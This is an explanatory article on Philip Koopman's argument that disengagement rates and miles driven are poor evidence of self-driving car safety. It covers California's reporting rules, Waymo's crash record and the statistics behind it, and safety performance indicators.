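# Philip Koopman's critique of disengagement counts and miles driven as measures of self-driving car safety

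## Disengagement reports as a measure of road-test safety

Developers of self-driving cars test them on public roads for years before removing the driver, and during that time outsiders have few numbers by which to judge them. People most often quote how often automated driving switched off during testing and how many miles the cars have covered. Once a fleet runs without drivers, people also cite its crash record. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, argues that these numbers do not show that the cars are safe, and that focusing on them can make testing more dangerous.

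Koopman is the principal author of UL 4600, a 2020 US standard for judging the safety cases of autonomous products, including self-driving cars. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. He also co-founded Edge Case Research, an autonomous-vehicle safety company. This gives him an interest in the debate, since a developer who accepted his view would need more of the work that such companies do. However, his argument about disengagements does not depend on his authority, and a reader can check most of it with simple arithmetic.

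### What California required

A test vehicle normally carries a safety driver, who watches the road and the car from behind the wheel and must take over when the car errs. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver or the system itself switches off automated driving during a test. Starting in 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's testing permits, required companies to report their disengagements every year.

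When a safety driver was aboard, the California Code of Regulations, in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted a disengagement only if the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, the circumstances and who or what had initiated it. The company also reported the miles each vehicle had driven in autonomous mode each month. Dividing the miles by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, the figure that press coverage and campaigners have used.

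California no longer requires disengagement reports. The latest reports, which the DMV announced in February 2026 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, cover December 2024 through November 2025. The DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, and announced them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies that test with safety drivers now report takeovers prompted by a system failure, along with hard braking, miles driven and collisions. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set August 26 as the start of monthly reporting. Koopman's objections still apply because the old figures still circulate and companies still test with safety drivers.

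### Why the rate misleads

The argument for counting disengagements is that the car should need help less often as the technology matures, and that the company can remove the driver when disengagements reach zero. Koopman replied in 2020 that this works only if everything else stays equal, and that very little stays equal in road testing.

Some miles test a self-driving car more than others. A company could collect a great many miles without a disengagement by sending its cars around an empty block at four in the morning in fine weather, but it would learn almost nothing. Koopman contrasts this with a drive across all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard. Less extreme differences also matter. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a car driven mainly on controlled-access highways will probably disengage less than one on crowded city streets.

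Safety drivers also differ in how readily they take over from the car. A cautious driver takes over when a cyclist wobbles, while another waits to see what the car does. Two companies with identical software and routes could therefore publish quite different disengagement rates, and one company could change its rate by changing its instructions to drivers.

These measurement problems are more serious because companies have a stake in the result. Developers disclosed so little else that commentators turned the annual figures into a race, and a company might reasonably fear that its next round of funding depended on its ranking. Koopman thinks this pressure affects borderline decisions, though he does not accuse companies of cheating on purpose. A manager who wants a better figure can encourage drivers to wait a little longer before taking over, or keep the car on easy roads, and believe in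 good faith that this is safe enough.

It is also unclear which disengagements companies should report. Everyone agrees that switching the system off at the end of the day to drive back to the garage should not count. Koopman gives a harder example, in which a company simulates what the car would have done without each takeover and reports the event only if the simulated car hits something. If the driver takes over near a pedestrian and the simulated car passes 10 or 20 feet away, leaving the event out seems fair. But the company would also leave it out if the simulated car missed the pedestrian by one inch.

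Companies do run simulations of this kind. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles and lists every actual contact between a Waymo vehicle and something else, plus every disengagement after which simulation predicted a contact. This rule is sensible for a paper about collisions, but it would exclude the one-inch miss. It isn't evidence that Waymo filtered its reports to California in the same way.

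A company's published disengagement rate can rise even when it is doing good work. It should expect more disengagements when it starts testing in rain, or when it retrains its drivers to step in earlier, which makes testing safer.

After the last set of reports, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. It used the figures to argue against Uber, Nuro's partner in a planned robotaxi service. Nuro's cars disengaged about three times as often per mile in 2025. That could reflect worse software, but it could equally reflect harder routes, a new vehicle or more cautious drivers. The two averages are not enough to tell which, though the drop is a good reason to ask Nuro about the cause.

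### The takeover that does not happen

Koopman's central objection is that disengagement counts leave out the dangerous event, when the safety driver should have taken over but did not. During testing, the safety of people on the street depends on the car and the safety driver together. A car that makes frequent mistakes may endanger nobody if an alert driver corrects each one in time. A disengagement is usually a sign that this protection worked.

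Koopman gives the example of a test car that runs a red light late at night. The driver sees that the cross street is empty, remembers that management wants good numbers, and does not intervene. Because the driver tolerated a serious error, no disengagement occurs and the company's figure improves.

A little algebra shows how far apart the two quantities can drift. Let *h* be the number of situations per mile that call for a takeover, *c* the share of them in which the driver takes over in time, and *f* the number of unnecessary, precautionary takeovers per mile. Then:

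disengagements per mile = *hc* + *f*

missed takeovers per mile = *h*(1 − *c*)

The disengagement rate can fall because the car improves (*h* goes down), because drivers become less cautious (*f* goes down), or because drivers miss more of what they should catch (*c* goes down). In the last case, for every disengagement that drops out of the report, a driver has failed to take over when needed.

Two hypothetical companies test the same software on the same streets. Company A tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. Company B tells its drivers to let the car handle the situation if it can.

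| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Situations that called for a takeover | 50 | 50 |
| Necessary takeovers made | 49 | 40 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 51 | 10 |
| Total disengagements | 100 | 50 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed takeovers | 1 | 10 |

B looks twice as good as A on the published figure, but its drivers miss ten times as many necessary takeovers. If B reports only the takeovers where a simulation predicts the car would have crashed without the driver's intervention, say 20 of the 50, its figure rises to 5,000 miles per disengagement with no change in how its cars or drivers perform.

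By the same formula, road testing can become more dangerous as a company's software improves. Suppose the software improves tenfold, from 50 situations that require a takeover per 100,000 miles to 5. The drivers, who now seldom have anything to do, go from catching 99% of these situations to catching 80%. Missed takeovers then double, from 0.5 per 100,000 miles to 1. The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is plausible. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that disengagements may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system has not changed.

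That warning applies to the best-known trend in the California data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, a drop of about 61%. Better software may well account for much of this drop, but the rate alone cannot show how much.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver did not take over in time, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Uber's disengagement rate would not have shown where the driver was looking.

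### What Koopman would measure instead

Koopman wanted California to stop demanding disengagement reports and to ask for measures of how safely companies conduct their tests. A transport department's job, in his view, is to keep people safe on the road, and it has no need to track which developer is ahead. Crash reports already serve that purpose, since they record harm done during testing. Beyond them, he would look at:

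- how attentive safety drivers are, and how their attention changes over a shift
- whether they take over correctly when they do take over
- how often a takeover fails, because it comes too late or never comes
- how often test vehicles break traffic rules
- how often they come close to a collision without having one

The first three concern the driver, which is where this list departs most from the old report. Attention is the easiest to watch continuously, for instance with a camera in the cabin, and a decline in the sixth hour of a shift would give a company a reason to shorten shifts before anything went wrong. Correctness matters because a takeover can itself cause trouble: a driver who swerves away from a harmless plastic bag may swerve into another lane. Rule violations and near misses concern the car and driver together, and they would pick up the red light that nobody stopped for.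 (Near misses also serve to predict harm after deployment, which is a separate use.)

Failed takeovers are closest to what Koopman cares about and the hardest to count. The vehicle's log records when a driver takes over, but not when a driver should have and didn't, and the driver may not know either. Someone has to review recordings and decide whether a competent driver would have stepped in, and reviewers can disagree. Searching the logs by computer helps only partly, because if the car never detected a pedestrian, its log can't show how close it came to them.

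Finding missed takeovers also takes considerable labor. Company B in the example misses one takeover per 10,000 miles. At an average of 20 miles per hour, reviewers would have to watch about 500 hours of driving to expect to find one, or 5,000 hours for Company A. The company doing the reviewing also has reason to hope that it finds few. Koopman called the change he was asking for hard, and he wanted the industry to propose the measures. The disengagement count was a poor measure, but it was easy to compile and outsiders could read it. No one has shown that a count of missed takeovers could be made comparable across companies, which leaves a gap in his position.

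### Others who reject the rate, and some who use it

Company executives also criticized the reports. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise and its chief technology officer at the time, complained that his drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution in situations the car could have handled. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, he also accused companies of choosing easy demonstration routes to keep disengagements down. Instead, he promised a statistically sound comparison of human drivers and automated vehicles in the same environment.

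The law firm Fenwick (2020) collected similar complaints, including Waymo's statement that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. Fenwick also criticized the written explanations, in which the most common description of a cause, "perception discrepancy," had no settled meaning. Toyota Research Institute described nearly all of its disengagements as proactive ones by the safety driver, while Pony.ai described each event in detail.

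Koopman and the executives agree on much, especially about easy miles, but they have different interests and concerns. The executives mostly worried that harmless takeovers made good cars look unsafe, while Koopman worried that companies would avoid takeovers to improve their image. A company could fully accept the executives' complaint and still have no plan for finding out what its safety drivers miss.

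A further, statistical objection would hold even if every company reported honestly. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) considered software reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the record of past failures and project it forward. They had used such models to predict future disengagements per mile. They consider these predictions valuable for planning but reject them as a basis for safety claims. One difficulty, which follows from the algebra above, is that even a perfect forecast of disengagements doesn't give the accident rate for a car with nobody at the wheel. Calculating that rate also requires knowing what share of the disengagements would have ended in accidents, and that this share will stay the same. New software or new roads can change it.

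Other researchers have found the data more useful. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) treats the disengagement rate as a measure of the reliability of the vehicle's AI. The data suit that purpose because they give the date of each event and each car's monthly mileage, and a cleaned version covers two years of testing by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. A Virginia Tech report lists disengagements as a leading metric, which is one meant to predict harm.

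Zhao and colleagues distinguish reliability claims, which concern how often a system fails, from safety claims, which concern only the failures that matter for safety. A carefully cleaned disengagement record might support a modest claim about how often a system needs help under given conditions. It is much weaker evidence about danger, and it can suggest the opposite of the truth about the safety of the test itself, as Company B shows.

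Studies of what causes disengagements are more reliable, because they do not depend on the total number being meaningful. A US Department of Transportation study used the California reports to classify why disengagements happened. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) summarizes several such analyses, in which problems with the system, including perception, planning and decision-making, accounted for more than half of disengagements. The share that humans initiated varied widely, with about half in a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016 and 25% in another sample. Some of the early reports also gave the driver's reaction time, but this is not the measure Koopman wants, because the DMV defined it as the time between an alert about a technology failure and the driver taking control. It leaves out errors that the car did not notice, since these produced no alert.

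Koopman accepts this use of disengagements as raw engineering data, provided that someone investigates why each one happened. An engineer can sort them by cause into software bugs, driver caution and situations that the designers didn't foresee. The rate at which unforeseen situations turn up is one of Koopman's preferred measures. He objects to publishing the unsorted total as a score.

### What California counts now

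California dropped disengagement reports, though an earlier draft of its new rules would have expanded them by requiring them every month, as the law firm Crowell described in *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load*. The industry collectively opposed the monthly reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV accepted the companies' argument that many disengagements are discretionary or routine, and concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

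Koopman got the repeal he had asked for, largely for the reasons the executives had given. The department describes the old rule as a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the regulation covered only technology failures and takeovers required for safety. Given this discrepancy, it is not surprising that companies' reports differed too.

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to report each time a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably, including cases of degraded performance. The company must report these takeovers regardless of the outcome a simulation predicts. This closes the loophole in Koopman's pedestrian example, at least when the company agrees that a malfunction caused the takeover. It seems debatable whether a bad decision by software counts as a malfunction when no part is broken,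 and the company makes the initial judgment.

The new braking reports are a clearer gain, because they do not depend on the safety driver's choice. A company must report when its automated system brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour). But the rule applies only on roads with a posted limit of 35 miles per hour or more, so a company need not report an emergency stop for a child on a 25-mile-per-hour residential street. The reports also miss cases where the car does not brake because it fails to detect the child.

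The reports are least likely to capture Koopman's example of a car running a red light. The driver did not take over, so there is no system failure to report, and the car did not brake, so there is no braking event either. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees such a violation can issue a notice that the company must pass to the DMV, but an officer is unlikely to be present on an empty street at night. The monthly reports also contain no measure of the safety driver's attention.

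## What a count of miles can and cannot show

Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody is left to disengage the system, so people cite total miles driven instead. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest US total. It reports 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human behind the wheel, through June 2026. That is enough data to learn a good deal about common events such as minor injuries. Koopman's criticism of mileage totals is mostly about deaths, which are much rarer.

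### Why 300 million miles

Suppose that a fleet's fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at a constant average rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*λn*). If the true rate were high, a long clean record would take a great deal of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which the clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the one where

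e^(−*λn*) = 0.05

*λn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

*λ* ≈ 3/*n*

If a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, its fatal crash rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than 3/*n* per mile. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing that a fleet is at least as safe takes about 300 million miles without one. Driving 100 million miles without a fatal crash is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 37% chance of doing so.

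The number of miles needed also depends on where the cars drive. Slides by Koopman (2023) give 2019 death rates ranging from 0.51 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina. Showing that a self-driving car matches the Massachusetts rate would take about 590 million miles without a death, compared with about 170 million for the South Carolina rate.

This argument entered the self-driving debate through *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. The study concluded that proof would take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles" (quoted in Zipper, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, 2026). The range is so wide because the miles needed depend on what is to be shown. The 3/*n* rule only gives an upper limit on the rate, while estimating the rate to within 20% takes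 about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of *N* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*N*. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the US rate that RAND used, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. RAND calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to drive that far.

Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reproduces an exchange about this figure on a mailing list for safety engineers. Derek Jones, who studies software engineering, called the 400 years silly and asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would need 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, answered that RAND had asked whether test driving could justify letting the cars onto the roads in large numbers. That testing would have to happen before a company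 could put 100,000 cars on the road. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had similarly argued in 1993 that the flying an airliner does before certification adds almost nothing to confidence that accidents will be as rare as one in a billion hours.

### The 20-year estimate

Koopman applied the rule to Waymo in a blog post. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, took the company's 50,000 paid rides a week and assumed 5 miles per ride:

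50,000 × 5 × 52 = 13 million miles a year

300 million ÷ 13 million ≈ 23 years

The calculation gives 19 years at 6 miles per ride and 16.5 years at 7 miles, so Koopman rounded to 20 years, all without a death. Waymo had said it was already saving lives, and he called that hype.

The post dates from around the middle of 2024. It mentions a recent crash into a utility pole, which happened in Phoenix that May. Its figure of 50,000 rides also falls between the weekly totals that eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives for May 2023 (10,000) and April 2025 (250,000).

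Koopman's figure of 20 years proved much too long as a forecast. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles through December 2025 in four metropolitan areas, and it added another 92 million there in the next six months, seven times what Koopman had assumed for a whole year. At this pace the fleet passed 300 million miles around the end of August 2026, a little over two years after the post. Koopman had specified "at current deployment rates" and expected the question to stay open for many years even with growth, but the 20-year figure was bound to go out of date quickly. It was also too long even at 2024 deployment rates, because it counted only miles with a paying passenger. Koopman told Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven empty. If the same was true in 2024, the estimate should have been nearer 12 years.

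The other half of his condition, zero deaths, failed before the miles arrived.

### The fatal crashes

At least three fatal crashes had involved a driverless Waymo car by late 2026.

On January 19, 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed a 27-year-old man. One of the waiting cars was an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about robot accidents. NBC Bay Area described the crash as the first fatal one involving a driverless car.

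On September 14, 2025, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the rider and drove off, as Boing Boing (2025) reported from Waymo's account.

The third death occurred on August 7, 2026, in Dallas, when an SUV struck a man crossing the street and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo. According to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026), the Waymo had detected him from about 150 feet away and slowed from 24 to 5 miles per hour before he hit its side.

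The number may rise. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that a crash on November 16 involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries.

The 3/*n* rule extends to a record with deaths in it. For *k* deaths, the upper limit is the average count *μ* at which *k* or fewer deaths would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ* + … + *μ*^*k*/*k*!) = 0.05

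| Deaths observed | Upper limit on the average count | Miles needed to support one death per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 474 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 775 million |

Each of these deaths adds roughly 150 million miles or more to the requirement. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a death every 100 million miles on average, so the requirement grows faster than the fleet's mileage. Only a fleet that is clearly safer than human drivers will eventually meet it.

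Two of the three deaths fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The third came after June in Dallas, which is outside the five areas in that total. If the two within the total count in full, the record excludes only rates above 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human average. If nobody else dies, Waymo would need 775 million miles with three deaths, which it would reach in early 2029 at its current pace.

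### What counts as a Waymo death

Matthew Raifman, a transport safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles that Waymo had reported at the time by its two fatal crashes. The result, Zipper reports, was one per 63.5 million miles, a worse death rate than that of human drivers, who go about 80 million miles per death.

Two deaths are too few to support that comparison. At the human rate, 127 million miles would result in 1.6 deaths on average, and a fleet with exactly that rate would have two or more deaths nearly half the time. It would have none 20% of the time, so zero deaths wouldn't have been conclusive either. The 95% interval around Raifman's figure runs from one death per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Raifman and Koopman both told Zipper that Waymo had not driven enough miles to support clear conclusions.

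Comparisons based on small counts have also been misleading elsewhere. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, points out that a single crash makes up a third of the statistical case. Without that crash, the ratio would have been about 1.

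Raifman's division also mixes units. The national rate counts each death once and divides by the miles of every vehicle on the road. Raifman counted each death in full against Waymo, although other vehicles were involved. Waymo explains the effect with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. If a fleet's rate is calculated the second way and the benchmark the first way, the fleet looks twice as dangerous as it is. Crashes recorded by US police involve 1.8 vehicles on average. If fatal crashes were similar, an average human-driven fleet would have been in about 2.9 of them over 127 million miles, and Waymo's two would be fewer than expected.

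Koopman disputes the slogan that Waymo has had zero deaths. He counts 0.47 "pro-rata fatalities", which assigns Waymo part of each death instead of all or none of it. He may have reached that number some other way, but splitting each death equally among the vehicles gives a similar result. The San Francisco crash involved seven vehicles and the Tempe crash three, and 1/7 + 1/3 is 0.476. On an equal split, the Dallas crash would add another half, bringing the total to about 1. Waymo rejects this kind of fractional count because it gives more weight to crashes that happen to involve fewer vehicles. That is a fair complaint, but a fractional count is still more comparable to the ordinary national death rate than Raifman's count is.

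One could instead count only the deaths for which Waymo was responsible. Zipper writes that the company was not directly responsible for either of the first two, and Dallas police said nobody was at fault in the third. Waymo's count would then still be zero, and it has driven close to the 300 million miles that Koopman first asked for. But the human benchmark would also have to include only deaths for which the driver was at fault, which would lower the benchmark and raise the required mileage. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that companies have an incentive to pick a baseline such as crashes where they were "more than 51% at fault".

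Any rule for deciding which crashes involve a car can also leave out a crash the car helped cause. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it was not qualified for freeways, and it stopped in the right lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The two passengers complained only of back pain. The Waymo had more to do with this crash than with any of the three deaths, but if the passengers had died, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not have counted them, because it leaves out crashes where nothing touched the Waymo.

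### Two billion miles

Koopman's estimate of how many miles are needed has risen over the years. In October 2023, when each company had driven about 5 million miles in San Francisco, Koopman (2023) said in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* that proof would take more than 100 million. In the 2024 post, he put the figure at 300 million. By January 2026, according to Zipper, he estimated that clear comparisons would take around 2 billion.

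The last two figures answer different questions, though a Waymo supporter could reasonably complain that the required mileage keeps rising. The 300 million miles would be enough only if nobody died, and at least one person had. Zipper doesn't show how the 2 billion was derived, but it is a sensible number. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have 20 deaths over that distance. A fleet would need 12 or fewer to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. If its true death rate were half the human rate, it would pass this test about 79% of the time, close to the 80% researchers usually aim for when planning a study. A fleet only 10% safer than human drivers would usually fail the test and would need far more miles.

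At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach 2 billion miles in about nine years, or much sooner if it keeps growing. Trent Victor, the company's director of safety research, acknowledged to Zipper that it lacks the mileage for statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Waymo bases its safety claims on injuries and airbag deployments, which are common enough to compare.

### Resetting the odometer

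This arithmetic assumes that the rate *λ* stays constant over all the miles counted. Koopman thinks this assumption is the weakest part of any mileage argument. Waymo keeps changing its software, and a new version could have a defect that the old one lacked. He told Zipper that nobody knows whether the car will be "a death machine" next Tuesday, and that companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after a major update. In the mailing-list exchange, Les Chambers goes further, arguing that changing a single line of code invalidates any claim based on operating hours. His example is a small rule change at the internet company Cloudflare that took down much of the web in July 2019.

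In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be to blame, and Waymo declined to address the suggestion directly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page lists an open inquiry into a Waymo that passed a school bus in Austin after the recall, on January 12, 2026.

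A strict reset, though, would make statistical proof about deaths nearly impossible. Federal crash filings name the software version. A January filing in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) lists "Version 10", and Platform Aeronaut shows the same version in a May filing and "Version 11" by July. Waymo's fleet drove around 60 million miles in the four months from January to May. If a version lasts half a year, Waymo would have to drive 50 million miles a month, over three times its recent pace, to collect 300 million before the next reset. Each version presumably also gets smaller updates, which Koopman suspects come weekly.

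Resetting the count of miles for each new version is quite practical for common events. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, so it has about 10 in a month of driving, where human drivers would have had 57. A new version that made ordinary driving much worse would show up within weeks, but one that caused rare, fatal failures would not.

Waymo defends pooling its miles across software releases. It argues that splitting them by release would weaken the statistics, and researchers who study automatic emergency braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. More than a third of Waymo's miles date from the first half of 2026, so older software accounts for a smaller share of the total each month. These are good reasons to pool miles when measuring what Waymo's cars have done so far, but they do not help in judging the next release,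 which Waymo assesses separately by testing. It says it checks every candidate release against set criteria before deployment, and Victor described "a combination of real-world testing and advanced simulations". Waymo's downloadable data cover crashes and miles, so outsiders cannot check the release tests in the same way.

### What could carry over

Miles driven before a software update still count as evidence of safety if there is separate evidence that the update did no harm. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the old version was as safe as a human driver, and 99% sure that the new one is no more dangerous than the old. The new version can be less safe than a human driver only if one of those beliefs is wrong, so they can be at least 94% sure that it is as safe. After 50 updates, each with its own 1% doubt, that minimum drops to 45%. This calculation treats confidence as a degree of belief,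 the approach Strigini prefers. He and his colleagues have worked on extending it to cars that change, and he reports that confidence after safe operation still depends heavily on how much there was beforehand.

Evidence is therefore especially useful if a company can collect it again for each release. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. A company could rerun such a set overnight on every version. But the set contains only fatal crashes between human drivers, so it can miss errors that people rarely make, such as stopping in a freeway lane after a routing error.

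Waymo's record is also somewhat reassuring, because software updates did not noticeably change its average reduction in injury crashes. In the total through December 2025, injury crashes were 82% below Waymo's benchmark. Subtracting that total from the one through June 2026 gives a reduction of about 82% in the newly added miles too, even though they included a new city and at least one new software version.

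New roads raise the same problem as new software. Koopman says that any change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's vehicle research center Mcity, told Zipper that Waymo had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo has since used freeways, and 13 of its cars reportedly drove into freeway work zones around Phoenix and San Francisco between April 11 and May 18, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California ordered the company off the state's freeways in November after more such encounters on Highway 101. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because the company still has too few freeway miles for a freeway comparison.

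## Leading metrics and safety performance indicators

Crash and injury counts are lagging metrics. A company can collect them only after its driverless cars are on the road, which is too late to help it decide whether to deploy them. For that decision, the company needs leading metrics, which are measurements meant to predict harm. Koopman proposed a range of them in a series of posts in December 2020 that included *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)*.

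Some of Koopman's leading metrics describe how the car drives, such as the share of time it follows another vehicle too closely to stop if that vehicle brakes hard. Others describe the engineering behind the car, such as the share of software defects that reviewers catch. He warns that teams tend to measure whatever is easy, and he wants them to state why they expect each measurement to predict harm, even indirectly.

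That link is hard to establish. Minor crashes, for instance, can predict severe ones if we know the ratio between the two. Koopman says we know it for human drivers, but it may be different for self-driving cars. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 82% below its human benchmark, but that figure alone doesn't show how much lower its death rate is. If Waymo's injury crashes are as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, its death rate should also be about 82% lower, but if they are 5.6 times as likely to be fatal, its death rate would be no lower than the benchmark.

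### Coverage and maturity

Koopman's leading metrics come in two main kinds. Coverage metrics measure how much of a task the company has completed, such as how much of the operational design domain (ODD) it has tested. The ODD is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. Maturity metrics measure how well the car performs, such as how often it makes an unsafe maneuver or mistakes one object for another.

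High coverage is necessary but not sufficient. If testers ran only half of a program's code, they could miss any defect in the other half, but running every line once does not prove that the program works. An ODD is harder to cover than code because it includes much more than a boundary on a map. It also includes local traffic rules, worn lane markings, the kinds of pedestrians on the street, and whether the trees have leaves. Leaves can affect how the car uses its laser sensors to locate itself.

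A company also cannot cover conditions it has not thought of. Koopman describes a test car in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. A billion miles of simulation would not have exposed the mistake if nobody had put kangaroos in the simulator.

Maturity metrics should settle near zero before the company deploys, although they can rise again when it adds snow or a new city to the ODD. They need to be read alongside coverage, because a low rate of unsafe maneuvers is weak evidence of safety if the car has been circling an empty block, as in Koopman's argument about disengagements.

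### What makes a metric an SPI

Chapter 16 of UL 4600, now in its third edition (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023), defines a safety performance indicator (SPI) as any performance metric specifically related to safety. Koopman thought this definition was so general that people could apply it to metrics with no bearing on safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed counting a metric as an SPI only if evidence supports it and a claim in the safety case depends on how it compares with a set threshold.

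A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a metric that is compared with a threshold to test a claim in a safety case. Its value must come from measurement, not theory. If the value does not meet the threshold, the claim is false. A metric that has no threshold, or that no claim depends on, is not an SPI.

Any metric that is not a safety performance indicator (SPI) is a key performance indicator (KPI). Fuel economy is a clear example, since it is useful for judging the product but normally has very little to do with safety. Smooth cornering is harder to classify, because a jerky ride might come from sloppy control that also causes crashes, or it might only annoy the passengers. Even the rate at which a camera misses objects is not an SPI by itself. Missing 1% may be fine in a car whose other sensors make up for it but unacceptable in a car that relies on that camera.

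Koopman uses the gap between a car and a bicycle to show what the threshold adds. Suppose engineers determine that, on a certain kind of street at a certain speed, the car must never pass within one meter of a cyclist. A gap of 1.1 meters is safe by this rule, but a gap of 0.99 meters is a violation, and the company has to correct the car's behavior even though the gap was only slightly too small. A car that breaks the rule can still have a larger average gap than one that never does. If it passes nine cyclists at 1.8 meters and a tenth at 0.7, it averages 1.69 meters, more than a car that always leaves 1.2.

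A car can also stay within safe limits and still give cause for concern. If its designers meant it to leave two meters of clearance and it consistently leaves 1.5, nobody is in immediate danger, but the car is not behaving as designed, and the underlying fault might be more serious in another situation.

### From a claim to a threshold

*Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (Koopman, 2021) includes a safety case with the claim that the car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects pedestrians and maneuvers to avoid them, and three smaller claims support it. The slides name suitable measurements, such as violations of a buffer zone around pedestrians, but set no thresholds. The thresholds below are invented for illustration.

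| Claim | Measurement | Illustrative limit |
|---|---|---|
| The car avoids pedestrians | Entries into the buffer zone around a pedestrian | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| It detects pedestrians | Share of pedestrians that each sensor misses | 1% |
| It maneuvers around pedestrians it has detected | Passes closer than the planned clearance, which is wider than the buffer | 1 per 10,000 passes |
| It stops if it cannot maneuver | Stops that end inside the buffer | 1 per 10,000 stops |

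Suppose the fleet passes 200,000 pedestrians in a month and comes closer than planned to 60 of them, when the limit is 20. Nobody is hurt, and the cars stay out of the buffer zone, so the first indicator is still within its limit. But the third claim is now false, and the top claim has lost one of its supports. The company has to find out why the cars came too close. If the software places people with strollers half a meter too far away, engineers can correct the error, or slow the cars near pedestrians until they have. They also have to revise the safety case, because the old argument depended on the cars locating people accurately.

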